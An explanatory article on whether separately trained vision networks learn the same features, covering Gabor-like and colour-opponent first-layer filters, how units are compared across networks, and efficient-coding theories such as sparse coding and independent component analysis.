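# Recurring features in vision networks, from Gabor filters to high-level units

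## What are the units of a vision network, and what would it mean for them to recur?

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes an image as input. The image enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. Most of this research examines classifiers, whose last layer gives a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The weights, which are the numbers each layer uses in its calculations, start out random. Training gradually adjusts them until the scores agree with the labels people gave to a large set of photographs.

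Nobody specifies what the layers between a vision network's input and output should compute. Yet researchers who study separately trained networks keep finding similar detectors for edges at a given angle, blue against orange, curves, fur, wheels and dog heads. The similarities appear across networks with different designs, and sometimes across networks trained on different images. How far this convergence goes is harder to settle, partly because "the same features" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

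### Convolutional networks

The convolutional network is the older of the two main designs. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of Stanford course notes, works through AlexNet as an example. AlexNet won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version holds 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. Each is a block of 363 weights, 11 pixels wide, 11 high and three colours deep. The layer places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, and adds the products and a constant. The sum is large when that patch of the image resembles the filter. The layer then moves the filter four pixels (the stride) and repeats the calculation. On an image 227 pixels square, the filter fits in (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 places across and 55 down, giving a 55-by-55 grid of sums. An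 activation function then acts on each sum separately; the most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting grid is the filter's activation map.

In a convolutional layer, a unit is one such channel, meaning one filter and its map, which has one activation per image position. CS231n instead counts each of the 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 positions as a separate neuron, while Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) use "unit" for the whole channel in *Convergent Learning*. The channel is the sensible thing to compare between networks because all its positions share the same weights. This sharing also reduces the layer's parameters from roughly 106 million to 34,944.

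Later layers work the same way, but their inputs are activation maps instead of pixels. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains that each filter slides a separate sheet of weights over each map below and sums the results into one new map. A filter with 96 input maps therefore has 96 sheets, so we can't view it as a picture as we can a first-layer filter, which has one sheet per colour. Many networks also include pooling steps, which shrink a map by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small window.

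The region of the image that can affect one activation is its receptive field. For a network with a single path from input to output, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width of the field after *L* layers as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where *k* is the filter width of a layer and *s* its stride. Two layers of three-pixel filters with stride 1 reach 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. If the first of them has stride 2, the reach is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Deep units can therefore respond to whole objects where shallow ones can respond only to fragments. The formula gives an upper limit, however. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the influence of the pixels has a bell-shaped distribution and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the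 theoretical one.

### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Their model cuts each image into square patches. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixel values into a vector (768 numbers long in ViT-Base, the smallest version), and the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from.

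Two kinds of block then alternate. In a self-attention block, each patch's vector receives a mixture of information from all the patches, weighted according to what the patches contain. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, the model separately expands each patch's vector into a hidden layer of 3,072 neurons, applies an activation function, and compresses the result back to 768 numbers. Each hidden neuron is a unit in the same sense as a convolutional channel, because it applies the same weights at every patch and so has one activation per position, here on a 14-by-14 map. ViT-Base has 12 layers and therefore 36,864 such units. Their theoretical receptive field is the entire image from the first layer on, because attention connects all the patches.

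### How researchers study a unit

A feature is the property of an image that a unit responds to. The simplest way to identify it is to run a large set of images through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. In vision transformers, looking at whole images can make the feature hard to identify. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined features extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions). It found that early features often activate on only a handful of patches, sometimes a single one, and that showing the top patches worked better than showing whole images.

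Dogs often appear with grass in photographs, so a unit's top images cannot always show which of the two it responds to. The alternative is to synthesise an image. Starting from random noise, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. What appears in the image is there because it activates the unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that unconstrained optimisation mostly yields high-frequency noise, so researchers penalise such noise or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps. The result is also only a single extreme example. For one unit of GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier also known as InceptionV1, the synthesised image had eyes and downward curves and looked like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images at once and pushed them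 to differ, some had no eyes. The photographs that activated the unit also included a spoon with a colour and texture rather like dog fur, so fur was a better description of what the unit detected than a dog's head.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied image synthesis to both convolutional networks and vision transformers, so the same method can be used to study both. Researchers dispute how much the synthesised images prove. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose synthesised images show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks behave on natural images. They also found that unmanipulated networks process synthesised images very differently from natural ones. If synthesis produces a picture of a curve from two networks, we have reason to suspect that they share a curve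 detector, but we also need evidence from photographs or controlled test images.

Some units have no single description. One GoogLeNet unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found no subtle property common to the three, and they call such units polysemantic. They propose that these units result from superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many units that mainly respond to other things, and so fits in more features than it has units. In the same network, they found that one layer has a clean car detector and the next distributes "car" over several units that respond mostly to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. A feature can thus be present in a layer as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, even if no single unit represents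 it.

### Four kinds of sameness

Suppose a researcher runs the same images through two networks and records the activations of one layer in each. The loosest claim is that the same kinds of detector appear in both. For example, both may have curve detectors, though perhaps in different numbers or at different angles. One-to-one correspondence is a stricter claim, that each unit has a partner in the other network whose activation rises and falls with its own. A shared subspace means that weighted sums of one network's units can reproduce the other's units, even if no two units match. The two layers may also share a pattern of similarities, so that any two images are equally far apart in both. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define the geometry of a representation by these pairwise distances, and they point out that the units' responses determine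 the geometry, but different responses can produce the same geometry.

For example, network A might have two units, one that responds to vertical stripes and one that responds to horizontal stripes. Network B has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees. Its first unit is the sum of A's two units, divided by √2, and its second is A's horizontal unit minus A's vertical unit, divided by √2.

| Image | A, vertical unit | A, horizontal unit | B, first unit | B, second unit |
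|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Horizontal stripes | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Grid of both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's units no longer match the vertical and horizontal units one to one, since B's first unit correlates at 0.71 with both over these four images. The subspace is unchanged, because subtracting B's second unit from its first and dividing by √2 gives the vertical unit exactly. The distances between images are also unchanged. Vertical and horizontal stripes are 1.41 apart in both networks, and each is 1 from the grid. Whether B "has a vertical-stripe detector" depends on whether a detector can be a direction or must be a single unit.

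The other claims don't always hold together either. Doubling the activations of one unit in A would change the distances but not the subspace, so an identical similarity pattern is a stricter condition than a shared subspace. Li and colleagues describe a case in which one network uses six units to span a space of human faces and another uses five. Both networks have face detectors and cover the same space, but a strict one-to-one pairing must match the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one.

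Rotation matters more in real networks than in the toy example. When Khosla and Williams (2023) applied a random rotation to AlexNet's first-layer filters in *Soft Matching Distance*, the familiar edge patterns almost entirely disappeared, although the two sets of filters would score as identical on several popular measures of similarity. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a similar loss in a deeper AlexNet layer. Its method, network dissection, labels a unit by how much its activation map overlaps with regions that people have marked in images, and a random rotation of the layer significantly reduced the number of units that received a label.

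When the unit axes carry meaning in this way, the layer has a privileged basis. Khosla and Williams suggest that ReLU may be responsible because it acts on each unit separately. In network B, it would turn the −0.71 into zero and change the distances. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) instead derives privileged axes from the constraints of the task. A privileged basis, whatever its cause, does not guarantee that two networks arrive at the same axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that the basis matters but that a network can reach the same accuracy with more than one basis.

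### The universality claim

The best-known statement of convergence comes from Olah and colleagues, who made three claims about neural networks and called all three speculative. The first is that features, understood as directions, are the basic elements of a network. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which are small subgraphs that build one feature out of others. For example, line detectors and simpler curve detectors feed into a full curve detector. The third claim, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

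This is a claim about kinds of detector and the wiring between them, and it does not require equal numbers of units or a one-to-one pairing. Correlation is not enough to establish it, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly over a set of photographs and still be different features. Olah and colleagues therefore set a demanding standard, which requires researchers to characterise a feature closely, show that this feature and not merely a correlated one forms in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights produces it. They judged their own evidence, a few low-level detectors in a handful of convolutional networks, to be "anecdotal" by that standard. If universality holds, researchers can reuse one catalogue of visual features across models, but if it mostly fails, they have to study each important model from scratch.

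### Baselines and shared training data

Some agreement between networks does not come from learning. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that convolution builds into every layer both locality and translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the image shifts the activation map. Two convolutional networks with random weights therefore share these properties before training. Random filters also give nearly identical activations for nearly identical photographs, so a comparison of similarity patterns can find agreement between two untrained networks. Khosla and Williams show that scoring each unit by its best partner also makes a layer with many units look similar to almost anything.

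The remedy is to repeat the measurement on untrained networks of the same design, with random weights. Only the excess over this baseline is evidence about training. Each design needs its own baseline, because vision transformers have much less image structure built in than convolutional networks.

No random-weight baseline can correct for shared training data. The four networks that Li and colleagues compared had the same architecture and the same ImageNet training images, differed only in their random starting weights, and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Features common to all four show that the starting weights matter little, but as evidence that features recur, the four networks are closer to one observation than to four. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that networks trained on the same data differ largely by a rotation or reflection,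 and attributes this similarity to shared experience and shared goals.

Finding a feature in two different architectures is limited evidence that it is general, because the networks can still share training images, methods and labels. Many vision transformers train on ImageNet-21k, which contains the standard ImageNet, so a transformer trained on the larger set and a convolutional network trained on the smaller one may have over a million photographs in common. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also used the same optimiser, batch size and weight decay for their transformers and their convolutional networks. ImageNet classifiers must distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and Olah and colleagues found many dog-related units in InceptionV1. A dog-head detector in two ImageNet classifiers may therefore reflect the labels more than anything general about vision. Finding the same detector in a network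 trained on Places365, which is labelled by type of scene, would be better evidence, though only about photographs that people chose to take.

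## Which filters appear in the first layer?

The first layer is the easiest place to check whether different networks learn the same features, because people can view each filter there as a small colour image. In convolutional networks trained on photographs, most first-layer filters show either a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the border, much like a Gabor filter, or one colour against another, such as blue against orange. However, most of the evidence comes from looking at the filters, and measurements support a weaker claim than their appearance suggests.

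### The Gabor function

A Gabor filter is a sinusoidal grating under a bell-shaped envelope. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024), which used a bank of these filters to model brain responses to images, gives the weight at position (*x*, *y*) as

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x' + \psi)$$

Here *x′* = *x* cos θ + *y* sin θ and *y′* = −*x* sin θ + *y* cos θ are the coordinates after a rotation by θ. The angle θ sets the orientation of the stripes, which run at right angles to the *x′* direction. The frequency *f* is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, so the stripes repeat every 1/*f* pixels. The phase ψ shifts the stripes under the envelope. At ψ = 0 a light stripe is in the centre, so the filter matches a thin line. At ψ = −π/2 the centre is a boundary between dark and light, so the filter matches an edge.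 The envelope's width is σ, and its shape depends on γ. If γ is below 1, the envelope is longer along the stripes than across them.

For a small example, take θ = 0, *f* = 1/4, ψ = −π/2, σ = 0.85 and γ = 1 on a grid of three by three pixels. The weights, to two decimal places, are

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.25 & 0 & 0.25\\ -0.50 & 0 & 0.50\\ -0.25 & 0 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose black pixels have the value 0 and white pixels 1. A vertical edge, with the left column black and the rest white, gives 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 1. A horizontal edge, with the top row black and the rest white, gives 0 because the weights in each row cancel. A uniform white patch gives 0 for the same reason. An edge at 45 degrees, with mid-grey pixels along the diagonal, gives 0.75, so a filter this small is only loosely tuned to orientation. Reversing the vertical edge gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Trained networks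 usually contain a near-copy of the filter with all its signs flipped, which responds to these reversed edges.

A colour-contrast filter compares colour channels. If it adds the blue value of a pixel and subtracts half the red and half the green, pure blue gives 1 and every grey gives 0. Orange, with full red and half as much green, gives −0.75.

### AlexNet's two streams

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained AlexNet, whose 96 first-layer filters came to include gratings at many orientations and frequencies as well as coloured blobs. The network was too large for the memory of one graphics processor, so they divided it between two, with 48 of these filters on each. The two halves exchanged activations only at certain layers. The filters on one processor were largely insensitive to colour and those on the other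 were largely specific to it, although nothing in the design assigned colour to either half.

Krizhevsky and colleagues report that this split occurred in every run, whatever the random starting weights. The only thing that could change was which processor ended up with the colour filters. This is a stronger kind of recurrence than gratings and blobs appearing each time, because the filters also divided into the same groups. It is still a judgement from pictures of the filters. The grouping presumably depends on the limited communication between the two halves of the network, so we should not expect it in a network with a single stream.

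Li and colleagues trained four networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, and found Gabor-like filters and colour blobs in the first layer of each. Within a layer, the most active units had average activations ten to a hundred times those of the least active, and the overall spread was similar in all four networks. The networks differed more in which filters were most active. In one, the most active first-layer filters were plain patches of black and blue, which was not the case in the other three.

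### Other architectures and datasets

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, replaced visual inspection with a measurement. They began with principal component analysis of small patches from the training images. This yields a set of patterns *u*, and for natural images each pattern is concentrated in a narrow band of spatial frequency, from smooth shading to fine detail. For a layer with *K* filters *w*, the energy in pattern *i* is

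$$e_i = \sqrt{\frac{(w_1\cdot u_i)^2 + (w_2\cdot u_i)^2 + \dots + (w_K\cdot u_i)^2}{K}}$$

A pattern's energy is calculated by multiplying each filter in the layer with the pattern, squaring the results, averaging them and taking the square root. The layer's energy profile is the list of these energies, which has 27 entries for patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. The alignment score of two layers is the correlation between their profiles.

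Two convolutional architectures, VGG11 and ResNet18, were trained on three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32×32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Training set | VGG11, different starting weights | VGG11, different numbers of filters | VGG11 and ResNet18 | VGG11, trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.13 |
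| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | −0.18 |

Trained filters were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies and much less to very high or low ones, while random filters were about equally sensitive to all frequencies. Networks trained on ImageNet had similar profiles. The low correlations in the last column show that the agreement comes from training. Changing the architecture reduces the agreement more than changing the starting weights does, but the agreement remains high.

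An energy profile measures sensitivity to frequency, however, and does not detect Gabors. Chowers and Weiss point out that it stays the same under any rotation of the set of filters. When Khosla and Williams rotated AlexNet's first-layer filters, the edge patterns almost vanished, but the energy profile would not have changed. The profiles of two layers could therefore correlate at 0.99 even if only one layer contained visibly oriented filters.

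### Patch embeddings in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, the first layer is the patch embedding, the matrix that turns each patch into a vector. Each number in the vector comes from one filter as large as the patch. ViT-L/32, a large version with patches 32 pixels wide, has 1,024 filters, each with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 weights. The operation is a convolution whose stride equals the filter's width, so each filter covers a patch only once, whereas AlexNet's filters move four pixels at a time and cover the same edge in several positions.

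Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that the leading principal components of these filters resemble plausible basis functions for the fine structure within a patch. This result describes the subspace the filters span, because each component is a weighted mixture of all the filters and can look like a grating even if no single filter does. There is also less reason to expect tidy individual filters. No ReLU acts on the patch embedding's output, so the reason Khosla and Williams suggest for a privileged basis does not apply.

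The training method also seems to affect these filters. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025) compared DeiT III, a recipe for training with labels, with DINOv2, a self-supervised method that needs no labels. The components looked qualitatively different, with DINOv2 appearing to produce more high-frequency patterns and DeiT III clearer ones. They saw this kind of difference both in ordinary vision transformers and in their own variant, which builds in a square's rotation and mirror symmetries.

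We can't attribute the difference to the labels alone. Nordström and colleagues trained their own variant on ImageNet both with supervision and with self-supervision, but the supervised training ran for 400 passes through the dataset, or about 520 million images. The self-supervised training ran for 125,000 steps of 1,024 images, or about 128 million, and used a different optimiser. The amount of training or the optimiser could also change how clean the filters look.

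### Colour opponency and the effect of a bottleneck

Neuroscientists call a cell opponent if some stimuli raise its response above a baseline and others lower it below that baseline. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, applied this definition to network units, with the activation on a black image as the baseline. They tested for spatial opponency with greyscale gratings of many orientations, frequencies and phases, and for colour opponency with fully saturated hues at every whole degree of the colour wheel. A unit that passes both tests is double opponent.

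Centre-surround filters compare a central spot with the ring around it. In primates, cells of this kind in the retina process the image before the orientation-tuned cells of the visual cortex do. Convolutional networks usually detect oriented edges without this earlier stage, but Lindsey and colleagues (2019) found that a narrow second layer, known as a bottleneck, can make centre-surround filters appear.

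Harris and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with two convolutional layers followed by up to four more. They varied the width of the second layer, the bottleneck, from 1 to 32 channels, and trained ten networks for each of the 30 combinations of width and depth. With a narrow bottleneck, the vast majority of second-layer units became spatially opponent, and the share of colour-opponent units rose towards 100% as the width fell to one channel. Units in the next layer became mostly non-opponent. In the deeper networks with wide second layers, the proportions were roughly the same across layers. Most colour-opponent units were also spatially opponent. Because the bottleneck is the second layer, these results describe early filters in general, not the first layer alone.

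Depth also matters. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) found that adding a layer shifts the whole pattern along by one layer, and suggests that the arrangement depends more on distance to the output than on distance from the input. If so, the second layers of a shallow network and a deep one may not be equivalent.

Harris and colleagues also changed the training images to see what opponency depends on. Shuffling the red, green and blue channels at random removed most colour opponency but left spatial opponency in place. Networks trained on greyscale images also developed spatially opponent units. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, where colour does little to identify the digit, spatial opponency was common in the second layer and colour opponency was low. When they cut images into squares and rearranged the squares, spatial opponency in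 the second layer fell moderately, and colour opponency fell by a similar amount. Colour opponency therefore depends on colours carrying consistent information and, to some extent, on the spatial structure of the images.

The effect of the bottleneck transferred only partly to other photographs. On ImageNet it appeared only in the narrowest networks, but these reached just 5% to 20% accuracy, so they are a poor test. Models trained on a dataset of six scene types reached up to 80% accuracy and had many more opponent units. Even in these models, the contrast between the later layers appeared only when the bottleneck had a single channel.

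Networks with random weights never showed opponency. Harris and colleagues take this as proof that training creates it, but the test itself may contribute to the result. A ReLU output can't fall below zero, so a unit that gives zero for a black image can't count as opponent, whatever its weights. Networks whose biases start at zero would fail for that reason alone. A second, more informative control used random filters with the same mean and variance as trained ones. These showed some opponency, but without the same arrangement across layers.

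### Exceptions to the usual picture

Some first layers trained on ordinary photographs contain no obvious Gabors. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with four learning rules, including backpropagation, the standard method. The first-layer filters were patches of opposed colours, not oriented gratings. The study scored each filter by dividing the peak of its frequency spectrum by the mean. A clean grating scores high because its energy is concentrated at one frequency. Filters trained with backpropagation averaged 1.99 (standard deviation 0.52), and filters with random weights averaged 1.73 (standard deviation 0.45). The averages for the other three rules fell between 1.73 and 1.82.

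The untrained filters in that comparison also looked like patches of opposed colours. A random filter's weights for red, green and blue almost always differ, so nearly any random filter contrasts some colours with others. Coloured patches in a picture of first-layer filters are therefore weak evidence of learning unless the untrained filters look different.

Filter size also limits which patterns the first layer can detect. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) notes that leading convolutional networks use filters only 3 or 5 pixels wide. If the filter in the worked example were three pixels wide, with ψ = 0 and the other parameters unchanged, the dark stripes would lie two pixels from the centre, outside the grid. The filter would then be a vertical bar with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which gives 2 for a uniform white patch and so responds to brightness as well as to lines. Stripes two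 or three pixels apart still fit in a filter this size. Coarser patterns are detected in later layers, which combine several small filters.

Other filters are untidy or almost inactive. Most first-layer filters in InceptionV1 are recognisable as Gabors or colour contrasts, but many are messy. InceptionV1 predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train, so too little of the training signal may have reached its first layer. A filter can also go dead if its sum is negative at every position of every training image, because ReLU then always outputs zero and training can no longer adjust the filter's weights. The wide range of activity that Li and colleagues measured shows that some filters in a picture of the first layer may contribute very little, though it does not prove that any were dead.

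First-layer filters resemble cells in animal vision less closely than they appear to, especially for colour. According to Harris and colleagues, opponent cells in early primate vision compare the responses of the eye's cone cells. The main axis in their networks ran from green to magenta, and most colour-opponent units were tuned to extremes of the red, green and blue input channels. Other units responded most to orange-red or cyan-blue. When they rotated all hues in the training images by 90 degrees, the orange-red peak moved by exactly the same amount, to green. These preferences therefore come from the colours in the photographs, not from how the input encodes colour.

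*A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) modelled the responses of 6,000 neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. It found that many of these neurons share features that differ from the Gabor filters described in textbooks. A network filter that does not look like a Gabor may therefore still have a biological counterpart, and fit to the Gabor formula is an imperfect measure of similarity to V1.

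### Resemblance and measured fit

A person can see that a filter has stripes like a Gabor function's, but measuring the resemblance requires a fit. A program searches for the parameters that bring a Gabor function as close as possible to the filter, and the correlation between the two shows how close it came. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) did this for a trained network to estimate each filter's position and orientation, then kept the 48 filters that correlated best with their Gabors. This is a sensible way to study orientation, but we can't use it to estimate what share of a typical first layer is Gabor-like, because the selection removes the poor fits.

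The mix of filters also depends on the network's design. The network in that study had an extra filtering stage in front, and the layer after it contained only filters sharply tuned to orientation. Without the extra stage, the same layer contained both oriented filters and round, Gaussian-like ones.

A good Gabor fit means more for a large filter than for a small one. A fit usually has eight parameters: five from the Gabor formula, two for the position of the centre and one for the overall strength. A close match is therefore informative for an AlexNet filter, which has 121 weights per colour, but means almost nothing for a 3 × 3 filter, which has nine. *Gabor filter incorporated CNN for compression* (2021) enlarged the 3 × 3 first-layer filters of two networks to 7 × 7, or 49 weights per colour, to fit Gabors to them. Even for large filters, the fits need to be compared with fits to an untrained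 network's filters, since a flexible function will match some random filters fairly well.

### Replacing the first layer with Gabors

If first-layer filters are essentially Gabors, then building Gabors in should reduce accuracy only slightly. The simplest test is to use fixed Gabor filters that are never trained. *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) did this in a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with Gabors spaced equally in orientation. Accuracy fell by 0.62% from a baseline of 99.09%. Digits are made of strokes and have no colour, so the task suits such filters unusually well.

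*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test with VOneNets, which place a fixed model of V1 in front of a standard convolutional network. The fixed part has 512 channels, and the parameters of its Gabors are drawn at random from distributions measured in V1 (*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, 2024). The DiCarlo Lab, which developed VOneNets, states that they "retain high ImageNet performance" and cope better with corrupted or deliberately altered images. The 2024 paper added a model of the processing that precedes V1. The combination was 18.5% more robust in relative terms than the standard network, but slightly less accurate on clean images. VOneNets also include added noise and units modelled on V1's complex cells, so their results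 do not isolate the effect of the Gabors.

Other networks learn the Gabor parameters during training, which is a weaker restriction. In *GaborNet*, Alekseev (2019) reports that such networks outperformed ordinary convolutional networks on several datasets. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) found accuracies close to those of standard networks, and sometimes higher. Its Gabor version of AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-100, learned blobs, bars and oriented edges similar to those of the original. The layer could produce only Gabors, so the similarity shows only that the Gabor formula can produce the shapes found in AlexNet, including the blobs. In *Gabor filter incorporated CNN for compression*, fitting Gabors to the first layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 and then retraining did not reduce accuracy.

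These results are consistent with Gabors being a good first layer, but they do not show that Gabors are better than other filters. Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. In the deeper networks, accuracy hardly changed, apparently because the later layers learned to compensate. The same may happen in a network that performs well with fixed Gabors, so a fair test would compare it with a network that has fixed random filters as well as one with an ordinary trained first layer.

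## Why do networks learn Gabor-like and colour-contrast filters?

Gabor-like and colour-contrast filters appear in networks with different architectures and starting weights, so the most likely cause is the photographs those networks are all trained on. Neuroscientists developed the main theory of how photographs could produce such filters before these networks existed, to explain why cells in V1 respond to edges. The theory derives the filters from the goal of efficient coding. Image classifiers aren't given that goal, so an explanation of their filters also has to show how training on labels could lead to the same result.

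### Redundancy in natural images

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that the visual system reduces redundancy. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) summarises his argument that an edge is a "suspicious coincidence" among pixels, and that a good set of detectors gives outputs that are as statistically independent as possible. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* describes Barlow's related hypothesis that sensory neurons represent the world accurately with as few of them active at any time as possible.

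Photographs contain a lot of redundancy because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, so their values are correlated. This correlation weakens with distance. Equivalently, the power of an image falls roughly as one over the square of spatial frequency, so stripes half as wide carry about a quarter of the power. These are second-order statistics, meaning that they describe relationships between pairs of pixels.

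Another regularity involves more than pairs of pixels. When a filter whose weights sum to zero moves over a photograph, most of its outputs are close to zero and a few are very large. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025), which examined the outputs of 42 Gabor filters, explains that this is plausible where a region has only a few prominent edges. Bell and Sejnowski found that their filters' outputs roughly followed a double-exponential distribution, in which about one output in 1,200 lies more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of heavy tails, is the average fourth power of the standardised output, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a double exponential.

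### Why correlations alone do not give Gabors

The obvious way to remove correlations is principal component analysis. A principal component is a pattern that the covariance matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is the variance of the images along that pattern. Suppose image statistics are the same everywhere, so that the covariance *c* of two pixels depends only on the distance *d* between them. For simplicity, let the pixels form a ring. Applying the covariance matrix to a wave of frequency *k* gives, at pixel *m*,

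$$\sum_n c(n-m)\,e^{ikn} = \left(\sum_d c(d)\,e^{ikd}\right)e^{ikm}$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, so the principal components are sinusoids that extend across the whole image with constant amplitude.

In a ring of four pixels, for example, each pixel might have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.2 between opposite pixels. Multiplying by the covariance matrix scales the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) by 2.2, (1, 0, −1, 0) by 0.8, and (1, −1, 1, −1) by 0.2, without changing their shapes. A localised pattern such as (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), which has a different shape, so it is not a component.

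Real patches have borders and their components are only approximately sinusoidal, but the conclusion holds. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, found that the components of 8 × 8 patches were not localised and that the vast majority did not resemble any known cortical receptive field. They obtained identical-looking components from images with the same power at each frequency but random phases. An edge consists of many waves that line up at one place, so random phases destroy edges. Since the components looked the same without edges, the method cannot be detecting edges.

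Principal components are also only one way to remove correlations. Rescaling them to equal variance, a step called whitening, gives outputs that stay uncorrelated under any rotation. One rotation gives sinusoids, and another gives centre-surround filters whose centre is a single pixel. Correlations give no reason to prefer the Gabors that lie between these two extremes, or either extreme itself.

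This limit applies to learning spatial patterns from correlations, but principal components can still be useful for other purposes. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) built a deep network one layer at a time without labels or backpropagation, using principal components only to combine channels at the same position. After training on 10,000 ImageNet images, the network's features were strongly related to human behaviour, although even untrained networks scored above chance.

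### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field started from the assumption that an image *I* is a sum of basis functions φ, each multiplied by a coefficient *a*. They looked for the basis functions and coefficients that minimise

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\left[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\right]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, so minimising it preserves information about the image. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ and scaled by σ. Three forms of *S*, including log(1 + *x*²) and |*x*|, gave similar results. With log(1 + *x*²) and λ = σ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for the coefficients (1, 0) and 0.81 for (0.71, 0.71), although both pairs have the same total energy. The penalty therefore favours codes with a few large coefficients and the rest near zero.

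For each image, the program holds the basis functions fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise *E*. After every 100 images, it changes each basis function in proportion to the average of its coefficient multiplied by the remaining error, which moves the function towards whatever the current code fails to reconstruct. It also adjusts the length of each basis function, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty on the coefficients by shrinking them and enlarging the basis functions to compensate.

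The training images were 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of the 192 basis functions were localised, oriented and selective for a particular scale. They had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of 1.3. Simple cells, the V1 cells that behave most like linear filters, have a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2. The kurtosis of the coefficients was 20. It was 7.0 with random basis functions, because the cost term pushes weak coefficients towards zero whatever the basis, so only the rise from 7.0 to 20 reflects what the program learned about images.

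### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski aimed for independence instead of sparseness. They also treated a patch **x** as a mixture of hidden causes **s**, so that **x** = *A***s**, and looked for a matrix of filters *W* whose outputs **u** = *W***x** recover those causes. The outputs are independent if their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, which is a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

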